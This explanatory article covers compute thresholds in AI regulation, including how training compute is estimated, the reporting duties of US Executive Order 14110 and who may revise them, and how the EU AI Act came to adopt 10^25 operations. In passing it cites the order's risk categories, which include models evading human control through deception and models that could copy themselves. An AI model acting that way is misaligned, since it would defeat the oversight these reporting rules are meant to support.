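# Compute thresholds for AI reporting requirements: how they are set and who updates them

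## What compute thresholds measure and how training compute is counted

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or "compute", above which a legal duty or presumption applies to the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It usually refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model on data. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to notify a government, describe its security measures or hand over safety test results. Some thresholds apply to hardware instead, and require the owner of a large computing cluster to report that it exists. A cluster is a group of many processors linked by a fast network so that they can train one model together.

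The United States introduced the first such threshold in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required reports on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, which legislators adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025, while the EU law remains in force. Some US states and South Korea have since adopted compute thresholds of their own. Because AI changes faster than legislation, lawmakers also have to decide who may revise the threshold and how. Developers, whose plans can run for several years, want to know in advance whether their next model will exceed it.

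### Operations and operations per second

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps to improve the model's predictions. This takes an enormous amount of multiplication and addition, mostly on floating-point numbers, which store their digits separately from their scale so that a computer can handle very large and very small values. One arithmetic step on such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

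FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and would take about 10,000 years to reach 10^26, which is why developers run thousands of chips at once. Many documents use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse.

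The executive order uses both units in a single clause, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters (Federal Register, 2023). The model threshold counts computation a developer has already done, while the cluster threshold applies to a machine's theoretical maximum speed, whether or not anyone ever trains a model on it. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, or about 29 days at 40% of that speed, which is closer to what real training runs achieve.

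The order's full phrase is "integer or floating-point operations". Integers are whole numbers, and computers can process them with different, often simpler circuits. Most AI training today uses floating-point numbers, but Heim and Koessler point out that this could change, and they advise legislators to write "operations" without naming a type. The EU AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer that switched its training to integer arithmetic could argue that the EU threshold did not cover its work. It could not make that argument under the American order's wording.

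Number formats also differ in precision. A chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit numbers, so developers use the shorter format where they can. A plain count of operations is still a roughly fair measure across the two formats. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this study and the 2024 paper with the same short title.

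### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers and outside researchers estimate the total number of operations in a training run rather than counting them one by one. They base the estimate on either the model's design or the hardware used to train it.

The estimate from the model starts with the fact that a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction. This takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. A backward pass follows, in which the computer works out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or four operations per parameter. The sum is six operations per parameter per token:

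training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In this formula, which researchers often call "6ND", N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer trains on the same data several times, its tokens count toward D each time.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly part of the attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in a passage to one another and takes more compute as passages get longer. Erben and colleagues checked how much this matters for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

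Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters not used for a token require no arithmetic, so N should include only the active ones. Two models of the same advertised size can therefore have very different training compute.

The estimate from the hardware ignores the model's design altogether:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

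Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of AI models, and its methods page, *Estimation*, puts utilisation at 30% to 50% for large runs.

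An invented model shows how the two methods work together. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters, all active, on 16 trillion tokens. The developer uses 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, for 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The first two rows below estimate the training compute for that run. Each of the other two rows changes one feature of the run.

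| Case | Calculation | Total FLOP | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above the 2023 US line (10^26)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, from its design | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Invented model, from its hardware | 16,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10^6) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Mixture of experts with 40 billion active parameters | 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^13) | 3.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
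| All parameters active, 42 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, barely |

The numbers in the first two rows agree because the example is built that way. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of real estimates for models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, and the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also note that no standard method exists. Because the EU and US thresholds are a factor of ten apart, an error of this size may not change which thresholds a model crosses. If the developer of the invented model had misjudged its utilisation, and the true value lay anywhere between 20% and 60%, the hardware estimate would range from 1.9 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still between the two thresholds. A developer whose estimate came to 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be less sure that its model was below the EU threshold. Guidelines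 from the European Commission (2025) accept either method, within a margin of 30%.

Experts disagree about which estimate to prefer, mostly because they assume different access to developers' records. Epoch AI works outside the companies and often has to guess utilisation, so it counts operations from the model's design when it can. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware estimate for regulators, who can ask the developer for its utilisation records. This estimate works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design and data. However, it counts everything the chips did, and if a law excludes certain kinds of computation, the hardware records may not be enough to separate them out.

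Future designs could also make the model-based formula inaccurate. BitNet, an experimental model, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit values. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 might fall as low as 0.16 for such a model. They derive that figure from energy use, however, so a rule that counts every operation equally would not reduce BitNet's count by as much.

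### Why governments chose compute as a first filter

A government that wants to know about the most capable models before their release can use training compute, which can be estimated before training begins. A developer has to settle on parameters, data and chips before it starts a run that may occupy tens of thousands of processors, and those plans contain everything needed for either estimate of compute. Measuring how much harm each model could do would be ideal, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and thorough tests of finished models are difficult and slow. With an early compute estimate, a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, while training is still under way.

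Compute is also expensive, which keeps most small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assume $1.80 per hour for an H100, a price they consider rather optimistic. At the same price and the 40% utilisation of the invented example, the cost is about $13 million and $126 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few universities or start-ups could pay that for a single run. This protection weakens over time because, by their figures, the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years.

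The expense also makes the measure hard to game. A developer that cut its training compute to stay under a threshold, without improving its methods, would end up with a weaker model. A threshold based on a test score would be easier to evade, because the developer might be able to lower its score on that test and leave the model otherwise as useful.

Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check a compute figure without seeing inside the model. A cloud company that rents out chips has records of how many a customer used and for how long, and can calculate compute from these without the customer's data or model design. So far, such checks are mostly hypothetical. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU AI Act lets regulators demand these records from cloud companies, and expect comprehensive checks to require new laws or international agreements.

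Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, the amount of error in its predictions. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute, parameters and data grow. Models with lower loss also tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage because they are more useful to people with bad intentions and because more people rely on them.

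Each step in that chain is less reliable than the one before it. Abilities do not always improve as smoothly as loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. Ability is an even less reliable guide to harm, because harm also depends on who uses a model and how well prepared society is. Heim and Koessler accept all this and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Some critics think it is too crude to be worth using, and improvements in training methods further weaken the connection between compute and risk.

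Heim and Koessler argue that compute is too crude a measure to justify more than light duties without better evidence. They would use it as an "initial filter" that brings a model to the regulator's attention and obliges the developer to test it. The test results would then determine which safeguards the law requires. Heim and Koessler would also allow a few precautions based on compute alone, such as stronger cybersecurity, as long as the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless. With a threshold of 10^25, the developer of the invented 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model. The results would determine whether the developer also had to restrict access to it.

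Other fields of regulation also use thresholds as a first filter. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create, although a large audience does not prove that a platform is harmful. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it begins a full ecological risk assessment. Compute filters leave many AI harms to other rules. A biased hiring tool can cause harm at any level of training compute, so Heim and Koessler would regulate it according to its use.

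The main weakness of their argument is that it defends compute by comparison, as the best measure available early in a model's life. It would be less convincing if regulators gained an easy way to predict capabilities before training, or if developers came to rely less on large training runs. The European Commission takes a similar position. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes it as calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most appropriate one for now.

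### The number, the counting rule and the power to change them

A legislature that adopts a compute threshold has to choose a number, write a rule for what counts towards it, and decide who may change either. Public debate tends to focus on the number, the most visible of the three. A low number takes up developers' and officials' time with many models that turn out to be harmless, while a high one may miss models that deserve attention. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced existing models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the EU figure covered models already in use and the US figure was aimed at future models.

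The counting rule can matter just as much for a model near the threshold. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, then refine it with further training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, because the scaling laws they rely on describe pre-training and a single model may be fine-tuned many times, often by other companies. They also found that fine-tuning usually added around 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The executive order's clause on models sets a threshold but doesn't list which stages of training count.

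Developers have since begun to use more compute in the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model designed for step-by-step reasoning, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. A model with the same split and 8.8 × 10^24 operations of pre-training would use 1.1 × 10^25 operations in total. That model would fall below the EU threshold if only pre-training counted and above it if all training did.

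Compute thresholds need repeated review because there are reasons both to lower and to raise them. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. Evidence that the models above it are harmless is a reason to raise it, and so are falling compute prices, which bring smaller companies above the threshold. The executive order gave this job to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with four other senior officials, and the AI Act gave it to the European Commission.

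Changing a compute threshold and changing the rules for counting compute can require different procedures. To amend the EU's threshold, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a formal measure that the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block. Much of the detail on how to count compute is in the Commission's guidelines, which it can amend or withdraw on its own.

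## October 2023: the US executive order sets temporary numbers and tells Commerce to revise them

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Much of the order asked federal departments to carry out studies or write guidance, but Section 4.2 also affected private companies. It told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models and owners of the largest computing clusters. It also set temporary thresholds that applied immediately and told Commerce to replace them with its own.

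### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce 90 days, until late January 2024, to impose the reporting duties. One duty applied to any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to. The order, published in the Federal Register, defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against such uses.

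The company had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, which are the parameters that training produces, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

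The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency within Commerce, had 270 days to write guidance for the red-team tests, so companies would be reporting without it for about six months. During that time they had to hand over the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and models that could copy themselves.

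An opinion piece in DC Journal pointed out that the order did not require anyone to run such tests and set no minimum standard for safety measures. Heim and Koessler think the reporting duty still put strong pressure on developers, because a company with no tests to report would look irresponsible. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in TIME's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) that it was "totally unclear" what the government would do with a bad result. Section 4.2 mentions no power to intervene, but Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the magazine that he expected the government to step in and perhaps even order a company to delete its model.

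The duty on cluster owners was simpler. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to tell Commerce the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not who used it or for what.

### The update clause and the default thresholds

Under section 4.2(b), the Secretary of Commerce "shall define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the measurable technical conditions that determined which models and clusters were large enough to report. The Secretary first had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but none of them had a veto. The clause did not require a vote in Congress or a new order from the president.

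"Shall" obliged the Secretary to act, but the clause set no deadline for the first definition and no interval between reviews. "As needed" let the Secretary judge whether a change was necessary, and the clause listed no factors to consider. Heim and Koessler recommend that Commerce check at least every couple of months whether the threshold is still appropriate, and more often if training methods or chips improve faster.

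"Technical conditions" is also a broader term than compute, so Commerce could have added a capability test, for example, or dropped the compute figure. In 2023 it had little to replace that figure with. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told TIME that experts did not yet know how to define which models were dangerous enough to report.

Until Commerce set its own conditions, these defaults applied:

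| Clause | Who reports | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(b)(i) | Developers of any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| 4.2(b)(i) | Developers of models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| 4.2(b)(ii) | Owners of computing clusters | Machines in a single data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |
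| 4.2(c)(iii) | US cloud companies, about foreign customers | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the conditions in the row above |

Commerce surveyed companies in January 2024 and proposed a reporting rule that September, but the default thresholds were still in effect when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The default thresholds did not fully match the order's own definition. The reporting duties concerned dual-use foundation models, while the thresholds applied to "any model" above a certain amount of compute. *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggests that the drafters likely assumed every model above a threshold would meet the definition. That assumption is plausible at 10^26 operations but much less so at the lower threshold for biology. A protein model with 5 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens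 would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is over the biology threshold. But it would have too few parameters to meet the definition, and its data might not count as broad. The order left it unclear whether the developer of such a model had to report.

### How large a cluster had to be

Owners had to report a cluster only if it met all three conditions in the table. The order describes the machines as "transitively connected", meaning that two machines count as linked if data can travel between them through others. The location condition let owners avoid reporting by splitting the same chips between two sites, each below the threshold. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models and clusters just under the limits, much as Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below US export restrictions.

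A capacity of 10^20 operations per second would require about 101,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, which can each perform 989 trillion operations per second. It would require about 320,000 of the older A100s, which can each perform 312 trillion.

These figures depend on which advertised speed counts, and the order did not specify one. Morrison Foerster cites 1,979 trillion operations per second for the same H100 and the same 16-bit numbers, which assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. At that speed, about 50,500 chips reach the threshold. An owner of 70,000 H100s would therefore have been above the threshold at the higher speed but below it at the lower one.

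A cluster exactly at the threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% utilisation. Smaller clusters could also reach that total, but would take longer. The 16,000 H100s that trained the invented 400-billion-parameter model have less than a sixth of the reportable capacity, but would pass 10^26 operations in about six months at the same utilisation. The developer would have had to report a model trained with that much compute, but nobody would have had to report the cluster. If the developer had failed to report the model, Commerce could not have relied on a hardware report to detect the omission.

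### Where the numbers came from

The order does not explain any of its figures. Information about their origin comes from proposals published earlier in 2023 and from officials' remarks when the order came out. Researchers have since offered interpretations, but these are weaker evidence of what the drafters intended.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* traces the idea of a compute threshold to May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best option available. The figure of 10^26 operations appears in a paper from that July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, where Anderljung and colleagues (2023) gave it as an example of a line a law could use to define potentially dangerous models. They also suggested exempting every model below the line, so that small and academic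 developers could be certain the rules did not apply to them. They estimated that the compute for a model at or above the line would cost nearly $100 million or more.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that they had no definite recommendation, and that no broadly capable model so far seemed dangerous enough to need such regulation. They also recognized that a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models as training methods improved. They suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as new models did better on standard tests, much as some US laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. The order instead made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for revising the threshold.

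Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation researcher who had worked on technology policy at the White House, proposed the same number in Senate testimony on September 19, six weeks before the order. Alstott (2023) said in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that a threshold of more than 10^26 operations would be "several times larger than any AI system made before". He wanted it to trigger much heavier duties than the order did. Developers would have had to keep their models secure and submit them to an independent assessment, and the government could have held back a model that failed. For hardware, he suggested reports on clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips, about a tenth of the order's figure.

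RAND may have directly influenced the text. In a 2024 letter to RAND's president, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, alleged that the organisation had played an "outsized role" in drafting section 4 and that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts. According to the letter, RAND's spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is openly partisan and mostly concerns alleged censorship, but even by RAND's milder account, its staff advised the drafters. Cruz's claim about Alstott's recommendations is overstated on compute, since the order uses the same model threshold but sets a cluster threshold ten times higher than Alstott proposed and imposes lighter duties.

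Officials gave one reason for setting the main threshold where they did, which was that no existing model reached it. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, a senior administration official told reporters that, as they understood it, the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was meant for the next generation. Scharre, who attended a briefing before the release, likewise told TIME that the threshold would not cover current models but would probably cover the next generation of leading models.

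Estimates of the largest models at the time fit this account. TIME cites Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, used about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon-180B, a large open model from the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI also found that training compute had been doubling every six months. At that rate, it would grow fivefold, from GPT-4's level to the threshold, in about 14 months.

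CIO Dive and an Associated Press story carried by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), described 10^26 as a number of operations per second rather than a total, which made the threshold sound much harder to reach. A machine that fast would need about 100 billion H100s.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the figure arbitrary. Officials deliberately chose a threshold that spared every model on the market, but 5 × 10^25 would have done so too. The same paper argues that some existing models were already useful for harmful activities, and all of them fell below the US threshold. Alstott had likewise told the Senate that existing models could already help non-state groups carry out biological attacks, yet he proposed a threshold above all of them. A government that believed this had reason to want reports on current models as well, but the drafters apparently gave more weight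 to early notice of future models.

The biological threshold is harder to explain. The officials quoted in CIO Dive and TIME do not mention it, and Alstott's recommendations on biology concerned companies that make synthetic DNA. One possible reason, from Heim and Koessler, is that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. That would suggest a threshold of 10^24, but the order's figure is ten times lower. The drafters may have been more cautious because they considered biological weapons especially dangerous, but this is a guess.

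Heim and Koessler doubt that any compute threshold suits biological models. Researchers know little about how these models improve with compute, and data quality matters more for them than for general models. The low threshold also removes much of the protection for small developers. At the chip prices the paper assumes, 10^23 operations cost less than $200,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Even so, few models had reached the threshold by July 2024. Heim and Koessler knew of one estimated to have done so.

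The origin of the cluster figure is just as unclear. The drafters may have worked backwards from the model threshold and chosen a machine that could reach it within weeks, since a machine running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Because developers can rent chips from cloud companies instead of owning a cluster, Section 4.2(c) told Commerce to propose regulations, also within 90 days, requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". A report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to pass on the same information, and US companies would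 have to stop supplying any that refused.

Section 4.2(c)(iii) separately let the Secretary decide which models the rule for foreign cloud customers covered, and revise that decision "as necessary and appropriate", without having to consult the other four officials. The default was narrower than the one for American developers because it combined the model and cluster thresholds. It covered a foreign customer only if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A customer who spent six months training on 16,000 H100s would not have been covered, because the cluster was too small. The biological threshold did not apply to cloud customers.

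Ten days before the order, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a stricter scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They modeled it on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who their clients are. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the compute used for existing models such as GPT-4, about a fifth of the order's figure. They also wanted the threshold to reflect factors other than compute, such as how well society could cope with the risks.

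DC Journal objected that the order gave the government no way to block a worrying sale. Its example was Falcon-180B, which its developers had trained on chips rented from Amazon. By the estimate in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, that training took only about one twenty-sixth of the default threshold of 10^26 operations, so Amazon would not have had to report it.

Section 4.2(d) also told Commerce to propose rules requiring foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records such as names, means of payment and internet addresses. In January 2024, Commerce published a proposed rule that covered both the training-run reports and the identity checks.

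### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The cloud provisions relied on the president's emergency economic powers over foreign transactions. The reports from domestic developers and cluster owners needed a different legal basis, because a president can bind private companies only with power that comes from the Constitution or Congress. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure industry could supply the military. In line with that purpose, Section 4.2(a) presents the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence.

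Critics objected that this stretched a law about industrial supply into one about AI safety. Mehra (2025) makes the case in detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The Act lets the president demand information, but Mehra argues that any such demand must serve the Act's own purposes, chiefly supplying the goods and services that national defence needs. Earlier presidents had used the Act to speed up the Alaska oil pipeline and obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and in Mehra's view the reports would mainly help the government design future regulation. She adds that courts might hesitate to read such an economically important power into general wording. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* proposes requiring congressional approval for new interpretations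 of the president's authority under the Act.

The main reply is that the order used one of the Act's milder powers. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Biden relied on Title VII, which covers information-gathering, and not on Title I, which contains the Act's central power to compel companies. Title VII is also broadly worded. The passage Mehra quotes lets the president obtain information to study whether American industry can support national defence. Since the years after the September 11 attacks, the Act's definition of national defence has included protecting critical infrastructure, which can mean computer systems as well as physical ones.

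Mehra argues in part that the reporting duties pursue vague social aims, such as less discrimination and better labelling of AI content, but the passages she quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle rather than its reporting requirements. The required reports concern weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models, which are much closer to defence. Mehra also accepts that courts might well uphold an order that required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She therefore objects less to compulsory reports than to the reasons Biden gave for them.

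The reply is weaker on whether the requirement serves the purposes of the Act, as even a mild power must. It is debatable whether learning that a model could help build a weapon has anything to do with industrial supply. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told TIME that using the Act to require disclosure was "very aggressive" and open to challenge. He thought a lawsuit unlikely because almost all the companies concerned were already working with the government voluntarily. He added that the government would have had a weaker legal case if it had used the Act to take action against the developer of an unsafe model. In January 2025 Mehra was still predicting how courts might rule, and Trump revoked the order that month.

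## 2023 to 2024: the EU AI Act adopts 10^25 and gives the Commission power to change it

The European Union was already negotiating over a compute threshold when President Biden signed his order. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate AI systems according to their uses. The European Parliament and the Council had to agree on one text to pass it, and by mid-2023 each had added rules for general-purpose AI. The Council's rules covered systems that might become part of high-risk products, and left the details to later Commission measures. Parliament put requirements for the underlying models, then usually called foundation models, into the law itself. Negotiators from both institutions and the Commission tried to settle the difference in meetings known as trilogues.

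### A threshold for "very capable" models

Spain drafted the compromises as holder of the Council's rotating presidency. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which Spain sent to member states on 17 October, suggested basic transparency duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for "very capable" models, defined as those whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which even their developers might not fully understand. Their providers, the companies that put them on the EU market, would have had to submit them to outside red-teaming, run a system for reducing risks and accept regular independent checks.

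Nobody had reliable tools for measuring such abilities, so the presidency proposed training compute as a stand-in. A provider whose model reached the threshold would have to notify a new AI Office, but could argue that the model was not very capable. In exceptional cases, the Office could also place a model below the threshold in the stricter group. The note therefore contained most of the final mechanism 13 days before the US order. The presidency gave no number for the threshold, but suggested setting it at the amount of compute that experts expected the best models of 2024 and 2025 to use, so that it would fit the models on the market when the Act took effect.

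The presidency also listed alternatives, including the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model. Officials could count those applications if companies had to name the underlying model when they registered a high-risk system. For general-purpose systems in wide use, the presidency proposed a separate group of duties starting at 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. The Digital Services Act also uses the 45 million figure for large platforms. User numbers measure how far a fault could spread, but they are available only after release, which is too late for precautions during training.

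Google (2023) rejected all of these measures in a paper that October, calling thresholds based on compute, training data or number of users unsuitable. Google wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, with a code of practice for the most advanced models.

France, Germany and Italy took a similar line on 18 November, when they circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct in place of rules in the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes their change of course to pressure from AI companies at home. Morrison Foerster's client note *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* reports that France and Germany argued regulation would put their own providers at a competitive disadvantage. The Commission responded with a compromise that kept two groups of models but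 weakened the duties. By 1 December, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023), the talks had stalled. The choice in those last weeks was between a compute threshold and no binding rules for models.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

The threshold first appears in a second note from the Council of the EU's presidency, which has the same title and is dated 28 November. It was set at 10^26, ten times the final Act's 10^25.

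| Text | When the stricter rules would presumptively apply | Who updates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency note, 17 October 2023 | Compute expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025 | Officials, "when needed", after consulting experts and stakeholders |
| Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or at least 10,000 business users in the EU | The Commission "is empowered" to adopt implementing acts |
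| Final Act, 2024 | More than 10^25 operations | The Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts "when necessary" |

Negotiators met on 6 December and, after 22 hours of talks, reached a provisional deal on foundation models that Agence Europe reported was close to the Commission's compromise. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a press report the next day that the compromise document set the threshold at 10^25. The figure may not have been new, since earlier drafts had also suggested it, according to Morrison Foerster's note. Parliament and the Council agreed on the whole Act on 8 December.

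The Commission has explained what the threshold is for, but not why the negotiators abandoned 10^26. At a press conference covered in Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act rules*, it said it chose the criterion to include important generative models and that the rules were not written with particular companies in mind. Its later question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, describes the aim as capturing models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far.

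That aim may explain the lower number. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and in late 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4. Its estimated training compute was between the two thresholds, so a presumption starting at 10^26 would not have covered it. The American drafters wanted to avoid covering existing models and had no such definition to satisfy.

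Another change to the text may also have influenced the number. Under the November draft, a model with 10,000 business users could have come under the stricter rules however little compute its developer had used. The final Act treats user numbers only as a factor in individual decisions, which leaves compute as the only automatic test. Both explanations are inferences from the drafts. The number may equally have been a political concession to Parliament, which had held out for binding requirements.

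The day after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) approved of the duties but called the threshold too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. A list that short matched the Commission's stated aim. Hacker was really objecting to that aim, since he thought less advanced models needed the same precautions.

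### Compute as evidence of capability

In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the article's second paragraph, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations.

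Compute is therefore only evidence that a model meets the legal test, which is based on capability. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that matched the best models on benchmarks would meet that test, and its provider would have to notify the Commission even though no presumption applied. The EU thus did not give small developers the firm exemption that *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested.

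The capability test refers to the most advanced models, so its standard rises whenever a better model appears, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. A model that led the field in 2024 could be far behind two years later and still be above the threshold.

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the capability condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission expects developers to know this before training ends. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model from the first section would pass 10^25 operations about 18 days into its 70-day run. Its developer could have calculated this from the training plan, so the two-week period could begin before training started.

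With the notification, the provider may argue for an exception by showing that, although its model meets the capability condition, it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This is harder than showing that the model is not very capable, which was all the presidency had suggested requiring in October, because low test scores are easier to produce than proof that a powerful model is harmless. A provider might still contest the presumption by showing that a large training run had produced a mediocre model, but Article 52 sets out no separate procedure for that argument.

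If the provider does not sufficiently substantiate its case, the Commission must reject it, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The article sets no deadline for this decision. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Designating a model below the threshold

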